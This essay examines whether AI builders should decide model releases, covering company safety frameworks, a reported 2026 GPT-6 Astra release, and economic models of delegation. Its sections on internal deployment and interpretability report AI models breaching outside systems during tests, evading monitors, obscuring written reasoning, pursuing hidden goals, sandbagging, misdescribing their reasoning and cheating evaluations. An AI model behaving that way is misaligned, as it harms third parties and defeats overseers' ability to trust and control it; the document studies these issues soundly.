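# Are the people who build an AI system the best judges of whether to release it?

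## What does it mean to release an AI model, and who decides?

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which a company sets by training the program on very large amounts of text and other data. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models. These companies mostly judge for themselves whether a new model is safe enough to release.

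Some argue that the people who built a system should decide whether to release it, because they know its limits and how it works better than anyone else does. Critics reply that well-informed people can still act carelessly or keep quiet about a danger, and that a company with a product to sell has a financial interest in the decision. How far either side is right depends partly on what a company does when it releases a model and who at the company decides.

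### Forms of release

Releasing a model means making it available outside the company that built it. In the most limited kind of release, the company gives access to a small group of testers it has chosen. A company can also put the model into a public product, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, or offer it through a programming interface (API), which lets other firms' software send requests to the model and receive its answers. In all of these cases the company keeps control of the model's weights, so it can monitor what users do, tighten the safeguards and switch the model off if necessary.

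Once people have downloaded a model's published weights, the company cannot get them back, and users can retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling severe risks, therefore calls for testers to try such retraining if OpenAI plans to release the weights.

Even where a company can withdraw a model, withdrawal only stops new use. Attack software that somebody has already written with the model's help remains, and thieves can still steal the weights from the company's computers. The point about theft comes from *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR argues that testing before sale suits cars and toys because the main danger falls on the customer, but that a powerful model can endanger the public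 while it is still in the laboratory. Besides theft, METR lists misuse by employees and the possibility that a model working as an agent (taking actions on computers by itself) will pursue goals that nobody gave it, perhaps during training.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or instead of release. An unreleased model can still cause harm. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Agents built on the model were taking a test of hacking ability at the time. Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during testing. Nobody had decided to release the model that breached Hugging Face, so even an excellent release procedure would not have prevented the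 breach. In August, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable.

### Who the builders are

At least four groups inside a company could call themselves the builders. Researchers trained the model and have seen it fail. Safety staff design and run the pre-release evaluations, which test the model's abilities and behaviour. Executives control the budget and the launch date. The fourth group is the board of directors, some of whom work full-time elsewhere. For example, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Fortune (2025) described a four-person panel under Kolter with authority to halt a release.

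The argument that builders know their model best is strongest for researchers and nearly as strong for safety staff. It is weaker for executives, who learn much of what they know about a model's dangers from other people's reports, and weakest for part-time directors. Formal authority tends to follow the reverse order. "The builders decide" could therefore mean that the people closest to the model decide, or that their chief executive decides after reading a summary of their work. An argument for the first arrangement does not necessarily support the second.

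Outsiders differ from one another just as much. An independent tester such as METR may get to know a model well, but only as far as the company grants access. Government institutes also test models, and governments sometimes know things the builders don't. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so its own staff cannot judge alone how much a model would help someone build one. A regulator or a state attorney general may have legal power over a company without ever having run its models. Most members of the public have neither access nor power, although they bear the harm if the judgement is wrong. Hugging Face was in roughly that position in July 2026.

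### The companies' procedures

Each of the three companies has published rules, called a safety framework, on which dangerous abilities it tests for and which safeguards each level of ability requires.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. Its two danger levels are "High", for models that significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical", for models that bring a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

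Staff first run automated tests and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from several departments, which can ask for a closer study by human experts or outside testers. For a model that has crossed a danger level, staff also prepare a Safeguards Report on how the harm could occur, how well the protections work and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, further testing or stronger safeguards.

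The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and can make decisions without them. OpenAI specifies that the group has no ability to "filibuster". Outside testers take part when OpenAI judges that a release warrants it and when testing is "available and feasible".

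The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI announced that the committee would become independent and have authority to delay a release. This arrangement gained stronger legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit arm and needed California's attorney general not to object. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and it can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety questions, directors of the for-profit company may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Disputes go to a San Francisco court.

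That makes the committee's veto more than a promise, but it leaves open how independent the committee's members will be. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' page from autumn 2026, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the for-profit board. The memorandum bars the committee's chair, Kolter, from the for-profit board, and he does not sit on it.

Most of the rest of OpenAI's framework is voluntary, and OpenAI can rewrite it. OpenAI (2026) addresses its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice.

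Anthropic's rules have moved furthest from fixed commitments. In its first policy, from 2023, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that approach in February 2026. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and states that Anthropic cannot commit to the industry-wide list unilaterally. Anthropic reasons that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

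Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, in which it argues whether the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks, instead of tying each danger level to a set list of safeguards. The May 2025 version of its policy required the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer to approve the release of a model above a danger threshold. The company also had to notify the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers, which is a much weaker power than the right to stop a release.

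Anthropic also thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. So at least one leading developer does not think developers should have the final say, although it still has that say for now.

Google DeepMind's central document is a safety case, a detailed argument that the company has reduced a model's risks to a manageable level. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, explain that the company reviews a safety case before any external launch of a model that has reached one of its "critical capability levels". It now also reviews one before large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research, which partly addresses METR's point. In April 2026 it added a lower tier of levels to catch less extreme risks sooner. The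 reviewers are insiders too. In the February 2025 version of the framework, Google DeepMind made bodies such as its own AGI Safety Council responsible for approval.

All three companies have left themselves room to respond to competitors. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It must do so publicly, without meaningfully raising the overall risk, and must stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. A company that invokes such a clause is judging the market as well as its model, and knowing the model well helps little in judging the market.

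### The decision on GPT-6 Astra

The procedure came under strain when OpenAI applied it to GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026. OpenAI's first notice, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), appeared on 7 August. The night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI had concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for cyberattacks. A model receives that rating if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

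OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the delayed release, an official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

On 18 August the company said it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Both the breach at Hugging Face and the worry about Astra had prompted this pause. According to Axios, OpenAI disclosed the same day that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the company was revising its rules while applying them to its most dangerous model so far.

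The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, and that the new safeguards were sufficient for release. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research, briefed reporters on the rating, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

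The release followed in stages, starting on 3 September with business customers in OpenAI's Daybreak programme. A version with extra cyber guardrails was to go to paying ChatGPT subscribers later. OpenAI blocked the most advanced hacking functions in both versions and planned to open them initially to a small group of testers. If a monitor flags an action, ChatGPT may ask the user to review it, while in the API the task stops. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), also published on 3 September, disclosed problems, including that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers instructed it to.

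The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards to a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified any in April 2025. In August, OpenAI slowed development and stopped some of it, but continued smaller-scale training. Because OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating together with its approval of the safeguards, Astra was never officially rated Critical without protections that the company considered adequate.

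OpenAI deserves some credit for acting on a possibility without waiting for a firm finding, even though, by its own account, the security work brought great cost and delay. Its procedure can also lead it to withhold a model. Later in September it held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. But OpenAI itself set the threshold, ran the decisive tests, chose the standard for the safeguards and judged that it had met that standard. In its four posts between 7 August and 3 September, it does not name the person who approved the release or mention any decision by the Safety and Security Committee. It also does not say which insiders shared the company's stated beliefs or whether any of them objected.

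Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has since joined that committee. He announced the move on 9 September, six days after the release. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that the rest of the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

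### What governments could do in 2026

No government had to approve Astra. Under an executive order of June 2026, American developers may give federal agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before a broad release, but the order expressly creates no licence or advance clearance. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that the US government had looked at Astra and asked for no changes. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) pointed out that this meant little, because the government had no approval to withhold. In Europe, the Commission has had the power to evaluate models since 2 August 2026, but only once they are on the market.

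On 12 June the US Commerce Department went beyond the voluntary scheme and used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October 2026 by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, examined these events and described the voluntary scheme as licensing in practice. The June order could work because Anthropic had kept the weights. If Anthropic had published them, the Commerce Department could have penalised the company but could not have recalled the models.

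## When does knowing a system better justify deciding its release?

Anthropic's staff presumably understood the two models withdrawn in June 2026 better than the officials who ordered the withdrawal. Whether such knowledge should settle who decides, as some people think, depends on how the builders would use it. Economists have worked out, at least for simple cases, how much bias an outsider should tolerate in a decision-maker who knows more.

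### The argument from knowledge

Anyone who has a model's weights can do more with it than a customer can. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard (2023) wrote that people with full access can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own material. They can also study its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and change the weights directly. A customer can only send a request and read the reply. Howard expected governments that try to regulate AI companies to be at the same disadvantage as customers.

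Builders also have the training data and the logs. Staff can search the data for test questions, since a good score on a question the model was trained on means little. The logs cover earlier versions of the model and its use inside the company, so staff may have seen a dangerous behaviour that no longer appears in the finished product.

Some of what a system's builders know is never written down. An engineer who has trained several generations of models may have a good sense of which odd results deserve another week of testing, yet be unable to state a rule for it. A company can give an outside tester its weights and logs, but it can't pass on this skill as easily.

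*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is Best Left to Researchers*, a 2019 essay on Libertarianism.org, appeared after OpenAI had held back its language model GPT-2. It argued that researchers must make the ethical decisions themselves because policymakers move too slowly to regulate new technologies and understand too little about AI. Speed does matter, as OpenAI showed when it decided overnight to restrict work on GPT-6 Astra.

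Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, went further on NBC in May 2023. He thought nobody outside the industry could understand the technology well enough to say where its limits should lie, according to Hetzner (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*. He wanted the main companies to agree among themselves not to race to the bottom. Futurism's *What could possibly go wrong?* also quotes him as saying in the interview that "there's no one in the government who could get it right."

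Neither of these defences supports everything the companies now do. The 2019 essay defends the judgment of researchers, who seldom have the final say at an AI company. It also concedes that AI researchers do not normally reject technically excellent work because of its likely social impact, and it calls for them to act together with people who understand that impact. Schmidt was less categorical by October 2023, taking the view that governments would need to lead the way with regulation (Harvard Gazette, 2023). Howard instead concluded from the builders' advantage that many more people should have full access, because he thought a licensing board would concentrate power and could be captured by the largest companies.

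Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has been the most prominent recent defender of letting builders make the final decision on release. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", two years after endorsing licences for some models, according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). In June 2026 he asked Congress to fund more testing at the Commerce Department and more government scientists who specialise in cyberattacks, biological weapons and national security. But he still opposed any power to block a release, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*.

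This proposal undercuts Schmidt's argument. If Congress can hire people able to evaluate a model, the government's lack of expertise is a shortage of staff and money, which Congress can fix. Leaving the decision to the company therefore needs another justification. In 2025, senators asked Altman how prior approval would position the United States to win a global AI race, so the answer concerned competition more than knowledge.

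By the end of 2026 the builders had largely stopped arguing that knowing their systems justified letting them decide on release. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies share limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence and prove their safeguards before each step. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested the same day that the government should have authority to block training or releases. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, read these statements as an admission that the companies don't trust themselves or each other in an unregulated race. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones can't. Sacks may be right about the costs, but his argument doesn't show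 that any company judges its own models well.

### Estimating the risk and deciding how much to accept

Deciding whether to release a model requires an estimate of how likely serious harm is and a release threshold, the highest probability of serious harm at which the decision-maker would still release it. Building the model helps with the estimate but not with the threshold, which depends on how much the decision-maker stands to gain or lose.

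Call the benefit B if all goes well and the harm H if it doesn't, and let p be the probability of harm. Releasing the model then brings an expected benefit of (1 − p)B and an expected harm of pH. If holding the model back brings neither benefit nor harm, release is worthwhile when

p < B/(B + H).

Suppose that for society the benefit B is 1 and the harm H is 99. Society's threshold is then 1/100, or 1%. If the company captures half the benefit and bears a tenth of the harm, it compares a gain of 0.5 with a loss of 9.9, so its threshold is 0.5/10.4, or about 4.8%.

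If the true risk is 3% and a company knows this exactly, it will release the model, because its own expected gain is 0.97 × 0.5 − 0.03 × 9.9, or about 0.19. For society, the expected value of the same release is 0.97 × 1 − 0.03 × 99, or −2. The company is right about the risk, so further testing would only confirm the 3%.

The gap depends on the company's share of the benefit relative to its share of the harm. If the two shares are equal, the company's threshold matches society's, however small the shares are. A company that captured a tenth of the benefit but bore half of the harm would have a threshold of about 0.2% and would hold back models that society would want released. This could happen if customers received most of the value while a single accident could ruin the company. Critics of AI companies usually assume that the company's share of the benefit is larger than its share of the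 harm. That seems likely for a catastrophe, since a company can't pay out more than it owns, but it is less obvious for smaller harms that mainly damage the company's reputation.

Knowing a model's risk can still matter more than having the right threshold. If half of all new models carry a 0.1% risk and half a 10% risk, and only the company can tell which is which, an outsider with society's threshold sees an average risk of about 5% and blocks them all. The company releases the safe models and holds back the dangerous ones, as society would want. If the dangerous half carries a 3% risk instead, the company releases every model, and blocking them all would have been better for society. The company's threshold does harm only when a model's risk is between 1% and 4.8%, so whether the company is the better judge depends largely on how many models fall in that range.

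The formula also assumes that a withheld model does no harm, which the breach at Hugging Face showed to be wrong. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. If a withheld model would still cause the harm with probability r, the threshold rises to (B + rH)/(B + H). With r at 0.5%, society's threshold rises from 1% to about 1.5%. A company can use this correction to argue for release, but it supports making internal use safer at least as strongly.

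Rivals complicate the baseline in the same way. The 2019 essay pointed out that others would soon develop something like GPT-2 whatever OpenAI did. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, withholding your own prevents less harm. But every company can reason this way about the others, and if they all do, they all release their models.

### When is it worth delegating to a biased expert?

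Economists study a related choice, which they call delegation. An outsider, such as a regulator, wants what is best for society but doesn't know the AI system well, while an insider knows the system but wants something slightly different. The outsider can let the insider decide, ask for advice and then decide, or ignore the insider.

The standard version represents the decision as a number between 0 and 1. For AI, 0 could stand for no outside access and 1 for publishing the weights. Each AI model has a right level of access, which economists call the state, and before anyone has examined the model, every level is equally likely to be right. The outsider's loss is the square of the distance between the actual level and the right one, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The insider knows the right level exactly but always prefers a level higher by b, the insider's bias.

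An insider who decides alone overshoots by b every time, so the outsider's loss is b². An outsider who knows nothing does best to choose 1/2, which gives an average loss of 1/12. The outsider therefore does better by delegating as long as b is below √(1/12), or about 0.29, which is a large bias, more than a quarter of the whole scale. If the only alternative to the builders were somebody who knew nothing about the model, the builders should usually decide.

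The outsider may not do better by keeping the decision and asking for advice, because the insider has a reason to exaggerate. With a bias of 0.1, an insider who thinks 0.5 is best for the outsider wants the outsider to choose 0.6 and will exaggerate to get it. An outsider who expects this will discount the report, and the insider will then exaggerate more. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that the insider cannot credibly give precise advice in this situation, and can in effect reveal only which of a few ranges the truth lies in.

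Jain and Roy (2026) give exact formulas for this version of the model in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*. With a bias of 0.1, the insider can credibly report only two ranges, below 0.3 and above 0.3, and the outsider responds with the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. An insider whose AI system is at exactly 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, and so gains nothing by misreporting. The outsider's average loss is about 0.031. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the insider can't say anything useful that the outsider should believe.

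The outsider therefore loses about three times as much by deciding on the insider's unverified advice as by letting the insider decide, where the loss is 0.01. The insider's bias is the same in both cases, but it shifts the insider's own decision by only 0.1, while it keeps most of the insider's information out of the advice.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that an outsider does better to let the insider decide than to decide on the insider's advice, provided their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the outsider's uncertainty. Keeping a veto is also usually worse for the outsider than delegating fully, unless the conflict is extreme. This may be because an insider who fears a veto will propose whatever is likely to pass, so the proposal reveals less about the model. A regulator's veto may therefore have drawbacks as well as benefits.

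These results change once the outsider can learn something independently. Suppose the outsider tests the model and gets an estimate with an error variance of 0.005, so it is typically off by about 0.07. The average loss is then 0.005, half the loss from delegating. More generally, an outsider who tests should keep the decision whenever the tests' typical error is smaller than the insider's bias, even if the insider knows the model better.

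Another option is limited delegation, where the outsider lets the insider choose freely up to a cap. In Jain and Roy's formulas, the best cap is 1 − b, where b is the bias, and the loss falls to b² − (4/3)b³. With a bias of 0.1, the cap is 0.9 and the loss is about 0.0087. Such a cap might let a company offer a model through its own products as it saw fit but not publish the weights.

| Who decides, with a bias of 0.1 | Average loss to the outsider |
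|---|---|
| Outsider with no information | 0.083 |
| Outsider on the insider's unverified advice | 0.031 |
| Insider with a free hand | 0.010 |
| Insider below a cap of 0.9 | 0.0087 |
| Outsider with tests of error variance 0.005 | 0.005 |

Advice can work better than delegation when it passes through a go-between. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* finds that, for some levels of disagreement, a minister does better to hear a junior official's advice through a senior official with the opposite bias than to delegate. In Jain and Roy's version, even an ideal neutral mediator beats delegation only when the bias is above 0.25, so it is still better to delegate to a mildly biased insider than to add a mediator.

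### Evidence that an outsider can check

Advice is weak in this model because the insider can say anything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with an older approach by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in which experts can withhold information but cannot lie. An AI company is in that position when it gives an outsider raw logs or lets the outsider rerun a test.

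Suppose the insider can prove the right level of access for a model, and the outsider knows this. An insider with the safest possible model will prove it, because the proof earns the widest access. The outsider can then infer from silence that a model is not among the safest, so an insider with the next-safest model also has a reason to provide proof. The same reasoning applies down the scale, until the outsider takes silence to mean that the model should have no outside access at all. The outsider therefore learns the right level of access for every model and loses nothing, which is better than every arrangement in the table.

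An outsider can learn something from a company's silence only if they know that the evidence exists. If a company ran forty tests and reports thirty, and nobody outside knows about the other ten, outsiders can't infer anything from the missing results. The outsider must also be able to understand the evidence. Tacit knowledge is hard to assess because an outsider can't easily distinguish an engineer's hunch that a model is safe from a wish that it were. The builders' case for keeping the release decision is therefore strongest when it rests on knowledge they can't show anyone.

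### Several builders

The delegation model has one insider, but several companies can release dangerous AI systems. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied groups in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. They assumed all the members care only about the common good and that their estimates of the action's value are right on average. The group still acts too often, because the action happens even if only the most optimistic member favors it. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

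If each of N companies would mistakenly release a dangerous model with probability e, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases such a model is 1 − (1 − e)^N. With five companies and an error rate of 5%, that is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If better knowledge cut each company's error rate to 1%, the chance would fall to about 5%. But removing every conflict of interest would leave it at 23%, because these errors don't come from self-interest.

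Bostrom and colleagues also give a version in which the errors follow a bell curve. If an action's true value is one standard deviation below zero, a single decision-maker wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. With four decision-makers, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. The problem is more serious when nobody can reverse the action, so it is worse for published weights than for a product the company can switch off.

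One remedy is for each company to ask what it would think of the release if it knew all the others had decided against it. In the bell-curve model, with some further assumptions about how valuable actions usually are, two decision-makers should each act only if they estimate the value at more than 0.54 standard deviations above zero. For four decision-makers, the threshold is 1 standard deviation. Companies could also share their evidence or agree to follow a majority vote. With a majority vote, a wrongful release would require three of the five companies to make the same mistake, and if their mistakes were independent, the chance of that would be about 0.1%, down from 23%.

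Schmidt's agreement among the main companies would be a remedy of this kind if they kept to it. The closest thing so far is the voluntary accord on self-policing that the AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Two months later, VandeHei and Allen saw no real enforcement of it.

A vote among builders has a further flaw, which Bostrom and colleagues noticed in general terms. If only those able to act may vote, the vote excludes organisations that could have developed a dangerous technology but chose not to because they thought it was a bad idea. It also excludes the people who would bear the harm, who may number in the millions.

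The same arithmetic counts against giving many outsiders a veto. If five approvers each have an independent 5% chance of blocking a good release, at least one will block it about 23% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as a version of the unilateralist's curse in which any one party can prevent an action, rather than take it.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on LessWrong, disputes that the curse is a reason for restraint. It points to people such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, who did great good by acting against prevailing opinion, and argues that conformity, punishment and the difficulty of doing anything new already hold lone actors back. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved history on balance. They answer that early resistance to independent thinking may have been excessive, and that scientists today meet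 much less of it.

The objection seems weak for AI releases. Most of the people in these examples faced powerful institutions that wanted them to stop, whereas a company that releases a model first can expect customers and investors to reward it. Even according to the post, sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution.

### How well do the models fit AI companies?

The figure of 23% assumes that companies err independently. They probably don't, since they use similar tests, hire from one another and read the same research. If all five always made the same mistakes, the chance of a wrongful release would be 5%, and a majority vote wouldn't reduce it, because all five would vote the same way. The true chance must lie between 5% and 23%, but nobody has a good estimate of where.

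The delegation model depends on stronger assumptions, several of which favour the insider. One is that allowing too much access is as bad as allowing too little. Suppose instead that it is ten times as bad for the same size of error. An outsider who knows nothing would then choose a level of about 0.24 instead of 0.5, and delegation would do better only if the insider's bias were below about 0.14, roughly half the earlier limit.

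Another generous assumption is that the insider knows the right answer exactly. OpenAI was at first unsure how to rate Astra. An insider's errors increase the loss from delegation to b² plus the variance of those errors. With a bias of 0.1 and an error variance of 0.005, the loss is 0.015, and an outsider could do better even with considerably worse tests than the insider's.

Other assumptions make the insider look less useful than a real company might be. The model contains a single decision, whereas companies release AI systems every few months and may want regulators to believe them next time. The model also lets the outsider choose from a continuous range of options, so any disagreement gives the outsider a reason to adjust the insider's recommendation. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) points out that this need not hold when there are only a few options. If the choice is whether or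 not to release, a slightly biased insider and an unbiased outsider will usually agree, and the outsider can follow the insider's recommendation without losing much. In the earlier example, they disagree only when the risk is between 1% and 4.8%.

The model treats the insider's bias, b, as common knowledge, but nobody knows how biased an AI company is. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) examines an outsider who knows only the largest bias the insider could have. To guard against the worst case, such an outsider should limit the insider's freedom as if the bias were that large. This also protects the outsider against every smaller bias, though an unbiased insider will face tighter limits than necessary. The bias can also change. *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (2026) lists training, culture, screening and internal controls among the ways to shift it.

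The outsider may also be biased, which is probably the best objection to letting a government decide. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the US government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. In the model, an outsider with a bias of g and an error variance of 0.005 causes a loss of 0.005 + g². This is lower than the loss from delegating to an insider with a bias of 0.1 only if g is below about 0.07. A competent agency that favours certain companies, or wants to punish one, could easily do worse than the builder.

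Finally, the insider in the model is a single person, but people within a company disagree. According to reporting that VandeHei and Allen cite, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed in November 2026 that their companies' most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and some wanted to stop training new ones. These employees have much of the knowledge the builders' argument relies on, but they don't make the final decision.

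## How well do builders know their own models, compared with outside testers?

The less accurately insiders estimate a model's risks, the weaker the case for letting them decide whether to release it. As Howard pointed out, builders have more material to work with than outsiders do. How much they understand is less clear, because nobody designs the inside of an AI model the way an engineer designs a machine.

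### Why training a model doesn't explain it

An engineer who designs a jet engine chooses each part for a purpose and can calculate what will happen if one overheats. The builders of an AI model choose much less. They pick the general layout of a neural network (a very large set of simple linked calculations), the training data, and a way of scoring the network's output. The weights, which set how strongly each calculation affects the next, start as random numbers. A program then goes through the training data in batches. For each batch, it calculates how a slight change to each weight would alter the score, then adjusts all the weights a little to improve it.

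After enough training, the network may be able to write software or prove theorems. But nobody chose what any particular weight should do, and the builders have no blueprint to consult when the model does something strange. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic compared the process to growing a plant, where the grower sets the conditions but can't predict the exact structure. He thought this lack of understanding was essentially unprecedented in the history of technology, and that outsiders were right to be alarmed by it.

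The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, gives an example of a builder not fully understanding its own model. Like other recent models, Astra writes out its reasoning as it works, and OpenAI's monitors read that text for signs of misbehaviour. Astra could control the text much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes the text less trustworthy. Unlike in earlier models, this ability grew markedly during reinforcement learning. OpenAI was fairly confident that its training had put no significant direct pressure on the written reasoning, and quite confident that changes to the network's layout weren't responsible. It was still looking for the cause when it released the model.

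### Looking inside the network

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers inside it. The main difficulty is that a single unit of the network usually helps represent many unrelated ideas. Researchers have partly solved this by training a second network to break the first one's activity down into "features", patterns that each correspond to something recognisable, such as a city or a mistake in code. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more.

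Researchers can also trace how features affect one another as a model produces an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers did this for a model adding 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrongly said it had carried the one, as children learn to do at school. The researchers warned that their method captured only a fraction of the computation, and that even a prompt of a few dozen words took a person hours to analyse.

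In another Anthropic experiment from the same month, one group trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and four teams who had not been told the goal tried to find it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model requests and read its replies, and it failed. This supports Howard's claim that full access matters, but the successful teams had not trained the model. Their access helped them, and a company can give that access to outsiders.

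Interpretability works less well when somebody has tried to defeat it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a contest on detecting "sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming in a test. One team prepared models, some of which sandbagged, and a second team tried to identify them. According to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, the results date from December 2025 and cover ten detection methods. Methods that read the networks' internal numbers looked more promising than those that relied on behaviour alone, but the second team still couldn't reliably tell which models were sandbagging.

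Amodei hoped that by 2027 interpretability would reliably detect most problems in a model. In September 2026 OpenAI was not close to relying on it for that. It assessed Astra's alignment (whether the model reliably acts as its makers intend) from what Astra did and wrote, and was still investigating alternatives, including monitoring based on internal activity. Most of what builders know about a new model therefore comes from testing it, which outsiders can also do.

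### Abilities that a test can miss

A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the testers may not have given it the right instructions, suitable tools or enough computing time. UK AISI found in 2026 that raising the limits on computing time changed how capable AI agents appeared and how fast the best models seemed to be improving.

Builders probably have the advantage over outside testers, since they know which set-ups suit the model and have the resources for long runs. Tests of Astra's hacking ability fit this pattern. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, concluded that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but recorded no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own investigation recorded successful attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and OpenAI gave Astra the Critical rating on that basis.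 The two evaluations may have used different targets, but Irregular's tests alone would have made a weaker case for that rating.

A test can also overstate a model's ability. On ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%. OpenAI worried that the models had already been exposed to some of these flaws, so it built a new version from flaws found in the previous three months. On that version, Astra scored 39% and Sol 5.5%, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit. But if earlier exposure explains much of the drop, the original scores overstated both models' abilities and understated the gap between them. Scores can also mislead because a model has cheated. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

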